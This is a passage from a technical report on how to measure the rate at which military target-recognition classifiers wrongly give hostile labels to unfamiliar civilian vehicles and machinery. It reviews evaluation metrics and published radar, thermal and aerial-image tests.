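where URR is the share of unfamiliar images that the classifier rejects, α sets the weight of each part, and t* is the threshold that gives the best result on a separate validation set. With α = 0.5, a classifier that names 90 per cent of known objects correctly and rejects 70 per cent of unfamiliar ones scores 0.80. So does a classifier with 70 and 90 per cent, though it accepts only a third as many unfamiliar objects. The validation set also has to contain unfamiliar objects. *SmoothOperator* avoids the measure for this reason, since those objects often come from a different collection.

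A simpler version of open-set accuracy divides all correct answers by all images, so it depends heavily on the share of unfamiliar images. If nine-tenths of the images show unfamiliar objects, a classifier that rejects everything scores 90 per cent. Other measures that pool known and unfamiliar images have a similar weakness. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2016) describes a contest in which systems identified 1,000 plant species among pictures that also showed other plants, mushrooms, food and people's hands. The main measure was mean average precision, which ranks the pictures given each species label by score and falls when wrong pictures rank near the top. The best result was 0.83 with no unfamiliar pictures and 0.74 when they made up 42 per cent of the test. When the organisers removed known pictures until three-quarters of the test was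 unfamiliar, no system scored above 0.45, even though the systems were unchanged.

Openness describes the test instead of the classifier. Scheirer and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and *A Federated Learning-based Lightweight Network with Zero Trust for UAV Authentication* (2025) gives a common form:

openness = 1 − √(2N_train / (N_train + N_test)),

where N_train is the number of classes in training and N_test is the number in the test, including the known ones. With 10 known types and 20 unfamiliar ones, N_test is 30 and openness is 1 − √(20/40), or about 0.29. With 90 unfamiliar types it is about 0.57. A test with no unfamiliar types has an openness of zero. A higher value is supposed to mean a harder test, but the formula only counts classes. Twenty kinds of haystack give the same openness as twenty kinds of tracked excavator.

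### Measures for detectors

A detector has to find objects in a larger scene as well as name them, and researchers use two further measures for it. The absolute open-set error (AOSE) is the number of unfamiliar objects to which the detector gives a known label. Wilderness impact (WI) measures how much unfamiliar objects reduce the detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) defines it as

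WI = P_K / P_(K∪U) − 1,

where P_K is the precision on known objects alone and P_(K∪U) is the precision once the test also includes unfamiliar ones. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections on images of known objects, and 800 are correct. Its precision is 0.80. The testers then add images of farm machinery, and the detector gives 50 machines a known label. Precision falls to 800/1,050, or 0.762. The AOSE is 50 and the wilderness impact is 0.80/0.762 − 1, or 0.05. *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection* (2023) writes wilderness impact as the AOSE divided by the number of detections of known classes, which gives the same result here: 50/1,000.

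Published values are hard to compare because researchers measure them at different settings. *Towards Open World Object Detection* sets the threshold so that the detector finds 80 per cent of known objects. *OSAD* (2024), a study of aircraft in radar images, uses a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5. It also multiplies the result by 100, so it would report the example's 0.05 as 5.

Neither measure shows how many unfamiliar objects the detector could have mislabelled. An AOSE of 50 is poor if the test contained 100 unfamiliar machines, but much better if it contained 10,000. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the AOSE by the number of labelled unfamiliar objects to get the normalised open-set error. This is the detector measure closest to a hostile-label rate, but it still counts civilian labels as errors. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022)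 criticises AOSE and wilderness impact for ignoring known objects that the detector calls unknown, and for describing only one threshold.

Detectors can also overlook an object. Researchers usually calculate AUROC and false acceptance from the detections alone, so overlooked objects are not counted. In one comparison examined by Montoya and colleagues, a detector trained on driving scenes found nothing above its threshold in 59 per cent of the images in one unfamiliar set. When they counted objects rather than detections, they found that detectors were more likely to give a known label to unfamiliar objects that resembled the known classes, and tended to overlook the rest. AUROC and false acceptance had shown no clear difference between these two groups.

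In a test for hostile labels, a harvester that the detector misses should count as not labelled hostile, although for a self-driving car, missing an unfamiliar object can be as dangerous as mislabelling it. If a detector misses 600 of 1,000 harvesters and labels 120 of the other 400 hostile, it has labelled 12 per cent of all the harvesters hostile, but 30 per cent of those it detected. Testers therefore need to state which total they used.

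### Counting hostile labels by image and by type

The plant contest shows that organisers can score the harmful labels separately. It was meant to help monitor invasive species, so Goëau and colleagues calculated a second score for 26 potentially invasive species among the 1,000. They kept the list secret to prevent teams from tuning their systems to it. One team entered the same system with and without an extra network for rejecting pictures that did not show plants. The score over all species missed most of the network's benefit. The network raised the score for the invasive species from 0.683 to 0.704, but it made almost no difference over all species, with a score of 0.738 against 0.736.

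For target recognition, the corresponding list is H, the set of hostile labels. If N is the number of images of unfamiliar civilian objects, the hostile-label rate by image at threshold t is

R_image(t) = (images with a label in H and a score of at least t) / N.

In the opening example this rate is 120/1,000, or 12 per cent. Suppose the test has 50 images of each of the 20 types, and the system labels every image of two types, a tracked excavator and a drilling truck, as hostile. Those two types account for 100 of the 120 hostile labels. The other 20 hostile labels are spread over 900 images of the remaining 18 types, a rate of about 2 per cent. The overall rate of 12 per cent therefore greatly understates the rate for the first two types and overstates it for the other 18 as a group.

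To count by type, testers first need a rule for when a type counts as hostile. One option is that more than half of its images get a hostile label:

R_type(t) = (types with a hostile label in more than half of their images) / (all types).

By this rule, 2 of the 20 types count, so the rate is 10 per cent. A stricter rule would count any type with at least one hostile label. If the remaining 20 hostile labels fall on ten other types, two images each, this rule gives a rate of 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. A rate by type is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers state their rule.

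Averaging the rates of the 20 types wouldn't reveal the problem, because with 50 images of each type the average is 12 per cent, the same as the rate by image. The table compares the example with two variations. In the first, the testers took only 10 images each of the excavator and the drilling truck. In the second, all 20 types have the same error rate, 6 hostile labels in 50 images.

| | Two types always hostile | Same, but 10 images of each of those two | Errors spread evenly |
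|---|---|---|---|
| Rate by image | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 40 of 920 (4.3%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Types hostile in more than half of images | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Types hostile at least once | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

With the same classifier, taking fewer pictures of the two worst types reduces the rate by image from 12 to 4.3 per cent, while the rate by type stays at 10 per cent.

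The two patterns of error also differ in how much voting across frames reduces them. If errors are spread evenly and are independent from image to image, a system that takes a majority vote over five frames would label a harvester hostile only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, because frames of the same machine from nearly the same angle are seldom independent. Voting does not help with the tracked excavator, which is labelled hostile in every frame, so every owner of one would face this error whenever the system processed images of the machine.

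For the same reason, 50 images of one excavator give much less information about other civilian machines than images of 50 different machines do. Kargın allowed for this by resampling whole statues instead of single photographs when calculating the uncertainty of the dwarf results. The number of types a test needs has to be calculated separately.

The rate by image partly reflects how an object's appearance changes with angle and distance, and the rate by type shows whether errors are concentrated in a few kinds of object. It seems best to report both, along with the full list of types and the number of hostile labels each received.

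### Limits on critical errors

Once errors are measured, evaluators still have to decide how many are acceptable. A common approach is to assign a penalty to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest total, but this is difficult in combat. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) notes that confusing hostile targets with friendly non-targets may have serious consequences that are hard to quantify. Kim (2008), in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, tried assigning penalties in a simulation and concluded that the approach is very subjective because the penalties depend on the decision maker and the battlefield situation.

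Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology developed an alternative that sets limits on errors instead of assigning them penalties. *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (Laine, 2005) applied it to systems that can leave an object unlabelled. *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets* (Albrecht, 2005) extended it to objects from classes the classifier was not trained on.

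Kim sets out the main formulas of the original framework. Every object belongs to one of three true classes: the target of the day, meaning the enemy target that the force most wants to find (T), another hostile object (O), or a friend or neutral (F). The system can output any of these classes or a non-declaration. A critical error is a hostile label on a friend or neutral, or a friend-or-neutral label on a hostile object. Mistaking one kind of hostile object for the other is a non-critical error. The probability of a critical error, given that the system declares a label, is

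E_CR = [P("hostile" | F)·P(F) + P("friend or neutral" | T)·P(T) + P("friend or neutral" | O)·P(O)] / P(declaration).

Quotation marks show the system's output, and "hostile" covers both hostile labels. The user sets separate limits on critical errors, non-critical errors and non-declarations. Without the limit on non-declarations, a system could avoid almost all errors by hardly ever declaring anything. The framework then searches for the combination of sensors, rules for merging their outputs, number of looks and thresholds that finds true targets at the highest rate for the time taken within these limits.

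The threshold settings that satisfy all the limits form the feasible region. Albrecht used its size to compare two classifiers, one based on stored templates and the other on a hidden Markov model, which interprets a sequence of looks at the same object. In some cases, 25 per cent of the possible threshold settings were feasible for the hidden Markov model and only 1 per cent for the templates. When the region is large, a threshold that is slightly wrong is more likely to still meet the limits. But a system with a large region can still make as many critical errors as the limits allow, so the region's size should not be read as an error rate.

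This framework suits the purpose of a hostile-label test much better than AUROC does, because it treats a hostile label on a neutral object as worse than a confusion between two tanks. It also includes out-of-library objects, which matters because a system could stay within its limits on familiar vehicles but exceed them on unfamiliar ones. However, Albrecht describes these objects as target classes missing from training, so testers concerned about harvesters would have to add civilian types.

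A test would need a separate limit for unfamiliar civilian objects, because the critical error rate averages over all classes in the test and depends on the share of each. Suppose only 10 per cent of the objects are civilian, the system labels 30 per cent of those hostile, it makes no other critical errors, and it declines to label a fifth of all objects. The critical error rate is (0.30 × 0.10)/0.80, or 3.75 per cent, so the system would meet a 5 per cent limit despite labelling almost a third of the civilian objects hostile. A limit on the hostile-label rate for civilian objects would catch this, and a limit for each type would also catch a single type of machine that is always labelled hostile.

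A later study of radar images, *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations*, divides rejection into two outputs. The system reports "out-of-library" for an object unlike anything in training and a non-declaration for one that resembles several known objects. Neither output adds to the hostile-label rate, but the distinction could help a user decide what to do next. Another image from a different angle may settle whether a vehicle is a tank or a carrier, but it is less likely to help with an object from a class the system was not trained on.

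### Rejection and missed targets

The easiest way to lower the hostile-label rate is to raise the threshold for hostile labels, but the classifier then also rejects more real targets. The missed-target rate is the share of images of known targets that get no hostile label, either because the classifier rejects them or because it gives them a civilian label. For the classifier in the opening example, the two rates might change like this (again with invented numbers):

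| Threshold | Hostile-label rate | Missed targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 40% |

If the user allows a hostile-label rate of up to 5 per cent and a miss rate of up to 20 per cent, only the 0.8 threshold meets both limits. If the user lowers the limit on missed targets to 15 per cent, none of the five thresholds meets both, and the user has to relax a limit or ask for a better classifier.

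Weighting the two kinds of error always gives a best threshold, but that threshold can depend heavily on the weights chosen. Suppose the system sees 1,000 unfamiliar civilian objects and 100 targets, and the user gives each missed target a weight of 1. If a hostile label on a civilian object has a weight of 0.2, the best threshold in the table is 0.7. With a weight of 0.5, the best threshold is 0.8, and with a weight of 1, it is 0.9. Few commanders could say which of the three weights is right, although the hostile-label rate is seven times as high at a threshold of 0.7 as at 0.9.

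A classifier can use a different threshold for each label. Calling a harvester a lorry is harmless in this test, so a developer can set a high threshold for "tank" and "armoured carrier" and a lower one for "lorry" and "car". The system then keeps most of its civilian labels but applies hostile ones less often. A single high threshold for all classes would also reject many ordinary lorries, which lowers the open-set accuracy without reducing the hostile-label rate.

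The balance between the two errors also shifts with image quality. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, studied the similar problem of deciding whether a face belongs to anyone in a database. They set a threshold on good photographs and then applied it to degraded ones. On the worst images, the system recognised fewer than 2 per cent of the people who were in the database, but it correctly rejected nearly everyone who was not, so the false acceptance rate alone would have made it look safer.

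They also tried dropping the score threshold and requiring several separately trained networks to agree on the same person. On good photographs, with one stored image per person, going from two networks to ten raised correct rejections from 65 to 94 per cent, and the system still accepted nearly everyone in the database. On photographs reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, the same change raised correct rejections from 75 to 98 per cent but cut correct acceptances from 52 to 28 per cent. A vehicle 5 kilometres away may cover about as few pixels, so testers should report the missed-target rate alongside the hostile-label rate, for the same threshold, sensor and range.

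## What have tests on military vehicle imagery found?

In published tests on military vehicle imagery, classifiers usually score known vehicles as more familiar than unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC mostly between about 0.8 and 0.95 when there are plenty of training images. However, most of the unfamiliar objects were also military vehicles, and none of the tests described here gives a separate figure for how often classifiers labeled civilian objects as hostile.

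### Early tests on radar, thermal and aerial images

Ross, Bryant and Zelnio (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, used the MSTAR radar images to measure the effect of out-of-library confusers. Their first system stored models of targets only and declared a target whenever an image matched one closely enough. They then added models of some confusers, so the system could check whether an object looked more like a confuser than a target. They also modelled how well targets and confusers usually match, which helped the system interpret each match.

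The additions helped even with confusers that the system had no model of. At a threshold where the system mistook 10 per cent of these confusers for targets, the additions raised the share of real targets it found from 40 to 65 per cent. At a threshold where it found 90 per cent of the targets, they reduced the share of these confusers it mistook for targets from 50 to 35 per cent.

These false-alarm rates resemble a hostile-label rate, because every confuser the system accepts counts as a target. But they can't be used as a rate for civilian objects, because the public MSTAR images show only one machine in common civilian use, the D7 bulldozer.

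In *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*, Scherreik and Rigling (2015) tested whether classifiers could reject vehicles of unfamiliar classes in thermal images. They sorted the vehicles into wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, and held one or more of these classes out of training. They compared ordinary support vector machines with two kinds that can reject an object. One adds a second boundary and rejects everything beyond it, and the other sets a probability threshold based on the data. They assessed naming and rejection separately, so that poor results on one would be visible even if results on the other were good. The classes were so broad that the test could show whether a classifier rejects wheeled vehicles in general, but not whether it can tell a farm lorry from an army lorry, which would belong to the same class.

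Bapst, Tran and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency tested aircraft instead of ground vehicles in *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models* (2017). Their main target was the C-130 Hercules, a four-engine military transport. They used Google Earth to collect 221 images of C-130s, 166 of the American P-3 patrol aircraft, 15 of the similar Russian Il-38, 737 of other aircraft and ten of empty background. They trained some recognisers on real photographs and others on distorted copies of a single computer model, then repeated the test with the P-3 as the target.

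The recognisers generally rejected the other aircraft well but struggled with look-alikes. The P-3 and the Il-38 received such similar scores that Bapst and colleagues concluded a recogniser could not tell them apart. One recogniser, trained on the computer model of the P-3, would have accepted C-130s as often as real P-3s. Training on computer models also shifted the scores, so the team still needed some real photographs of the target to choose a threshold.

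The success with other aircraft may come partly from how the team cropped the images. Every crop was the size of a C-130, so it cut off the edges of a large passenger jet and left a wide margin around a small aircraft. Bapst and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the target. Confusion between similar aircraft could also affect civilian ones, since Lockheed developed the P-3 from its Electra airliner and Ilyushin developed the Il-38 from its Il-18 airliner. A recogniser that confuses the two patrol aircraft might also accept either airliner, but the test had no separate group for them.

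### Eight vehicles in visible and thermal images

Safaei and colleagues, whose method adds a binary classifier for each known class, used eight vehicle types from DSIAC, a US collection of visible and thermal images. Six are military: the wheeled BTR-70 and BRDM-2, and the tracked BMP-2, T-72, ZSU-23 and 2S3. The other two are a pickup and a "sport vehicle". The team randomly chose five types as known and treated the other three as unfamiliar. They made three of these random draws and ran each experiment three times. They cut out each vehicle using the bounding boxes supplied with the data, so the results don't include errors a detector would make.

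The table compares the AUROC of their method with that of a simple threshold on softmax scores.

| Range | Visible, softmax | Visible, new method | Thermal, softmax | Thermal, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| 2 km | 0.894 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| 3 km | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| All three combined | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.920 | 0.929 |

Safaei and colleagues' lead on the combined images was 0.002 for visible images and 0.009 for thermal ones. They describe this lead as considerable, but both figures are smaller than the standard deviations of their results, 0.014 and 0.023 respectively. At 3 kilometres the standard deviations were much larger, at 0.07 for visible and 0.09 for thermal images, so the result at that range probably depends heavily on which three vehicles are unfamiliar.

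The new method had a clearer lead in open-set accuracy, the share of correct answers on known and unfamiliar vehicles together. With the ranges combined, it reached 86.3 per cent on visible images and 86.4 per cent on thermal ones, compared with 81.1 and 78.1 per cent for softmax. But accuracy depends on the threshold, and Safaei and colleagues report the threshold only for their own method. On visible images at 3 kilometres, OpenMax was slightly more accurate than the new method, at 81.8 per cent against 81.2.

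An accuracy of 86 per cent does not show how often the classifier accepted unfamiliar vehicles as known ones. If each of the eight types supplied the same number of test images, three-eighths of the images showed unfamiliar vehicles. The classifier could have accepted anywhere from none of these, if all its errors were on known vehicles, to about 37 per cent, if all its errors were on unfamiliar ones.

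The random draws also mix civilian and military vehicles. Of the 56 ways to choose three unfamiliar types from eight, 20 include no civilian types, 30 include one, and 6 include both. The errors may therefore include a pickup labelled as a sport vehicle or a T-72 labelled as a 2S3. The published figures don't separate these from the error that matters most here, a pickup labelled as an armoured vehicle.

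Scherreik and Rigling tested open-set recognition for ATR on thermal images in 2015, and Bapst and colleagues tested it on aircraft in 2017. Sisti and Bennette presented *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition* in 2022. Safaei and colleagues, whose work came later that year, mistakenly believed that theirs was the first on the problem.

In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) later used the method to separate ships from clutter in satellite photographs. Both the full method and a simpler binary classifier identified unknown images better than OpenMax did. Patel is one of the method's original developers.

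### Eleven vehicles in thermal images

Cuellar and colleagues used only thermal images from the same collection, but with eleven types. They added the BTR, the MT-LB and the D-20 towed gun, and called the second civilian vehicle an SUV. They chose three fixed divisions instead of drawing types at random. The table shows the AUROC of their method, which adds a second network, and of three existing methods.

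| Known types | Unfamiliar types | New method | Better-trained softmax | Tight class clusters | Artificial confusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military | T-72, ZSU-23, pickup, SUV | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Five tracked, all military | Four wheeled military, pickup, SUV | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Four wheeled military, pickup, SUV | Five tracked, all military | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

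In the last row, the method that trains with artificial confusers did worse than guessing. It tended to score unfamiliar tracked vehicles as more familiar than the wheeled vehicles it was trained on.

Three of the four methods did worse when trained only on tracked vehicles and tested on their ability to reject wheeled ones than they did on the mixed division, even though people find the two groups easy to tell apart. The image size may be one reason. Cuellar and colleagues shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the detail of wheels and tracks. The training classes may be another. If every known vehicle has tracks, tracks don't help the network tell the classes apart, so training does little to teach it to recognise them. It may then fail to detect that a pickup has none.

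The division with seven known military types comes closest to testing how often civilian vehicles receive hostile labels. Every known label is military, so the classifier gives a hostile label to any pickup or SUV it accepts. The false acceptance rate for these two types would therefore be the rate of hostile labels. But Cuellar and colleagues reported a single AUROC of 0.90 for the pickup, the SUV, the T-72 and the ZSU-23 together. If the four types supplied equal numbers of images, this figure is the average of four separate values. It could be 0.80 for both civilian vehicles and 1.00 for both military ones, or the reverse. The division with five known tracked types has the same problem. In the remaining division, the pickup and the SUV are known, so it doesn't test unfamiliar civilian vehicles.

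The set-up also affects the score considerably. On thermal images from this collection, Safaei and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.92 for a softmax threshold. Cuellar and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.80 for a softmax threshold on a network with improved training. They used much smaller images, a different network and different known types, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

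### Radar tests with in-library and out-of-library confusers

Flynn and colleagues tested whether many networks together reject confusers better than one. They used ten targets, three in-library confusers and further out-of-library confusers from MSTAR and from SAMPLE, a collection that pairs real radar images with simulated ones. All the training sets included simulated images of the targets and in-library confusers, and most also included 50 to 250 real ones. All the test images were real.

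| | One network, 250 real images | 25 networks averaged, 250 real images | One network, no real images | 25 networks averaged, no real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.912 | 0.952 | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Accuracy on targets, without rejection | 86% | 92% | 43% | 35% |
| Overall accuracy, with rejection | 71% | 74% | 41% | 32% |

With 250 real images, averaging 25 networks almost halved the share of target-confuser pairs that the system ranked in the wrong order, from 8.8 to 4.8 per cent. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first few networks, while the AUROC kept rising slowly as the team added networks. A variant in which a small extra network learned to combine the 25 outputs had almost the same AUROC, 0.951, and an overall accuracy of 76 per cent.

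An overall accuracy of 74 to 76 per cent is low for a system with an AUROC of 0.95. When Flynn and colleagues left out the confusers and turned off rejection, the system identified 92 per cent of the targets correctly. They attribute much of the difference to confusers that the system accepted, many of which it labelled as class 6 or class 9. They identify these classes only by number, so a reader can't tell whether the system labelled the confusers as tanks or army lorries, or whether the bulldozer was among them.

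The choice of threshold may also make the overall figures better than they would be in use. Flynn and colleagues chose the point on the curve where the share of confusers rejected most exceeded the share of targets wrongly rejected. They probably drew that curve from the test images, in which case they tuned the threshold on the same out-of-library confusers they were testing. This choice also gives equal weight to rejecting a given share of targets and accepting the same share of confusers, which a user worried about civilian objects might not want.

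Testers who plan to use simulated civilian machines have reason for caution, because the single network identified only 43 per cent of the targets correctly when it was trained without real images. Adding just 250 real images, or about 19 for each of the 13 types in training, doubled this figure.

### Held-out vehicles among easier objects

Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, tested classifiers that learn from one to 25 labelled images per class. Inkawhich first trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90 per cent of them showing ship-like targets and none showing the MSTAR vehicles. Inkawhich then trained a small classifier to recognise seven MSTAR types, chosen at random in each run, and at the same time trained it to give the unlabelled images equally low scores for every class.

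The three remaining MSTAR types served as unfamiliar vehicles. Inkawhich also tested handwritten digits, pure noise, and simulated radar images with three kinds of background. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over 250 runs.

| Unfamiliar images | 1 training image per class | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Simulated, road background | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
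| Simulated, medium background | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Simulated, grass background | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The held-out vehicles were the hardest to reject at every training size. With one image per class, the classifier did little better than guessing. More training images greatly improved rejection of these vehicles but made little difference for the other unfamiliar images, probably because the classifier needs detailed information about each target to reject a similar vehicle.

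Without the unlabelled images in the second stage, the held-out vehicles were instead among the easier objects, with an AUROC of 0.82 at 25 images per class, while the digits fell to 0.22, far worse than guessing. The classifier usually scored a handwritten digit as more familiar than a real armoured vehicle. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves it for further study. This result is a reason to include objects very unlike the training images in a test, even when they look very easy to a person.

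The good results on simulated images don't establish that the classifier would reject real civilian vehicles, because it may have recognised that the images were simulated, regardless of what they showed. Inkawhich had removed the simulated bulldozers and tanks to avoid confusion with known types. In the tests that held out MSTAR vehicles, the real bulldozer would be unfamiliar in about 30 per cent of the runs, but the results combine it with the other types.

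### Ten radar vehicles, divided in different ways

Other researchers have divided the same ten MSTAR types differently. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) uses six as known and four as unknown. *Threshold-free Adaptive Open-set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition* generates artificial images of unknown classes and trains the classifier to put them in an extra class, so no threshold has to be set beforehand. It tests this classifier on MSTAR and SAMPLE images.

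Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, trained a model on seven vehicle types and held out the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72. Their method reached an open-set accuracy of 89.0 per cent, and OpenMax reached 73.7 per cent. A threshold on the largest logit reached 86.7 per cent. The method of Safaei and colleagues reached 86.8 per cent, so its extra binary classifiers gave almost no advantage. The bulldozer and the ZIL-131 lorry were among the training types and all three held-out types were armoured vehicles, so the test does not show how often a model gives hostile labels to unfamiliar civilian objects.

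Xiao and colleagues found that, in their network before the improvements, the features of unfamiliar vehicles overlapped mainly with those of the BTR-60 and the 2S1. The BTR-60 is a close relative of the BTR-70. It is also the only one of the seven known types that shares a scene with the BTR-70 and the BMP-2 in the public images. The network may have confused the vehicles, the ground around them, or both.

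The ground around a vehicle can have a large effect on recognition. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a network trained and tested on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out still identified the right type 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A network pretrained on other radar images reached 79 per cent. Inkawhich's crop to 64 by 64 pixels removes much of the ground but not all of it. Researchers could check for this effect by repeating an open-set test with the vehicles blanked out. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5, part of the result comes from the ground.

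### Detectors that call everything a vehicle

Liezenga and colleagues tested the reverse case by comparing public detectors trained mainly on everyday images. The detectors' training data probably included fewer tanks and howitzers than civilian objects. The test images, from the STORE collection, contain 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles, including T-72 tanks, BMP-1 fighting vehicles, cars and vans.

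Liezenga and colleagues merged all civilian and military vehicles into one class, "vehicle", so a detector was correct if it gave that label to a tank or a van. The detectors had no hostile label to assign. The team acknowledge this limitation and note that a human operator would have to assess the threat from each detected vehicle. They did not intend the detectors for operational use.

Even on this simpler task, the best detector, a version of RT-DETR, reached an average precision of only 29.3 per cent. Average precision is the share of detections that are correct, averaged over different levels of recall, which is the share of objects found. Further training on civilian drone images improved results in aerial views but worsened them in ground views. For one version of RT-DETR, average precision rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent in aerial views and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent in ground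 views.

Some errors concern a vehicle's outline rather than its identity. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps enough with the box a person drew. In one example, the person's box included a tank's gun barrel and the detector's box did not. Liezenga and colleagues question whether that matters in use, since the detector did find the tank. On small objects seen from the air, however, no detector exceeded 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure. A military recognition system built on such a detector would miss many vehicles and so never label them. Its hostile-label rate could then stay low because of missed detections rather than accurate labelling.

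### Forty civilian vehicles in radar images

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents a much larger set of civilian vehicles, with radar images of 40 types in five scenes. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, all 40 are civilian: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 lorries and 4 special vehicles. The stated total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and the public release has 97,375 separate images. The radar viewed the vehicles at four downward angles, from 15 to 60 degrees.

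The official tests vary the scene, the angle and the radar settings, but they don't hold out vehicle types. One experiment in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* comes close to doing so. A network was trained on all 40 types at one angle but only 30 of them at a second angle, then tested on naming vehicles at the second angle. The experiment was repeated with different types left out, until every type had been among the missing ten. For comparison, another network was trained on all 40 types at the first angle only.

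| Difference between the two angles | Right label if all 40 types are missing at the second angle | Right label for the ten missing types if the other 30 are present | Missing types labelled as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71% | 69% | 26% |
| 30° | 41% | 29% | 69% |
| 45° | 22% | 9% | 90% |

At a difference of 45 degrees, the network mislabelled nine in ten images of the missing types as types it had seen at that angle. Adding training images of the other 30 types made the results for the missing ten worse. The paper suggests that the network learned to use the angle as a clue, and so classified images that appeared to come from the second angle as one of the 30. It named those 30 types correctly 69 per cent of the time, so a user could easily have concluded that it worked reasonably well at that angle.

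The network had seen every type at some angle, so this is not strictly an open-set test. It had no way to reject an image, and none of its labels was hostile. But a military classifier could fail in a similar way. If its developer has images of tanks from a steep angle but images of civilian lorries only from a shallow one, the classifier may label a lorry seen from a steep angle as a tank. As a simple safeguard, the paper proposes passing an image to an analyst when the training images of a possible class were all taken from angles very different from that of the new image. The system can check this because the angle from which it took the image is normally recorded.

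Testers could run a classifier trained on MSTAR tanks on the unfamiliar civilian vehicles in ATRNet-STAR, but no published test appears to have done so. The result would be hard to interpret because the two datasets were collected with different radars in different places. The classifier might reject every bus only because the image quality is unfamiliar.

### Where the errors go

In several tests, the classifier assigned the unfamiliar objects it accepted to a few known classes. Flynn and colleagues found two such classes, and Xiao and colleagues found two that overlapped with the unfamiliar vehicles. In the radar test by Novak and colleagues, most of the Humvee images accepted at the coarser resolution went to one class, the M113. The hostile-label rate could therefore depend largely on whether one or two classes are military. If the classifier tends to label unfamiliar vehicles as civilian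 lorries, many of the errors do not produce a hostile label. Nearly all of them do if it tends to choose an armoured carrier, but the developer may be able to remove many of these errors by raising the threshold for that class alone.

Such a calculation needs civilian objects in the test, and few tests have them. In the table, the D7 bulldozer counts as civilian.

| Test | Sensor | Known types | Unfamiliar types | Civilian types among the unfamiliar |
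|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safaei and colleagues | Visible and thermal | 5 | 3 | 0 to 2, depending on the draw |
| Cuellar and colleagues, mixed division | Thermal | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Cuellar and colleagues, tracked types known | Thermal | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Cuellar and colleagues, wheeled types known | Thermal | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Inkawhich, held-out vehicles | Radar | 7 | 3 | 0 or 1, depending on the draw |
| Xiao and colleagues | Radar | 7 | 3 | 0 |

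The civilian vehicles in these tests are a pickup, an SUV (or "sport vehicle") and a bulldozer. None of the tests includes a combine harvester, a drilling truck or a shelter.

The usual measures also make hostile labels harder to find. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), radar researchers used to report the probability of detection and the probability of false alarm, which is the chance that the system mistakes a non-target for a target. In recent years, accuracy and average precision have become the most common measures of detection. The older false-alarm measure was closer to a hostile-label rate, although it too depended on which non-targets the researchers chose.

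Cuellar and colleagues could report the missing figure without collecting new images. In their mixed division, every accepted pickup or SUV already has a hostile label. They would only need to separate the scores for these two vehicles from those for the T-72 and the ZSU-23, choose a threshold, and count the accepted pickups and SUVs. That would give a hostile-label rate for two types of civilian vehicle in thermal images.

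## How many kinds of object does a claimed error rate require?

Suppose testers have a complete list of the unfamiliar types of civilian object in a district. They draw 40 types at random and take 250 images of each, and the classifier gives none of the 10,000 images a hostile label. Because they tested only 40 types, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 7.2 per cent of the types on the list would receive a hostile label. If every image were independent evidence, they could claim with the same confidence that the hostile-label rate is below 0.03 per cent. To bring the limit on types below 1 per cent, they would need to test about 299 types without a failure. Neither limit on types covers those missing from the list.

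### Why 250 images of one tractor count for so little

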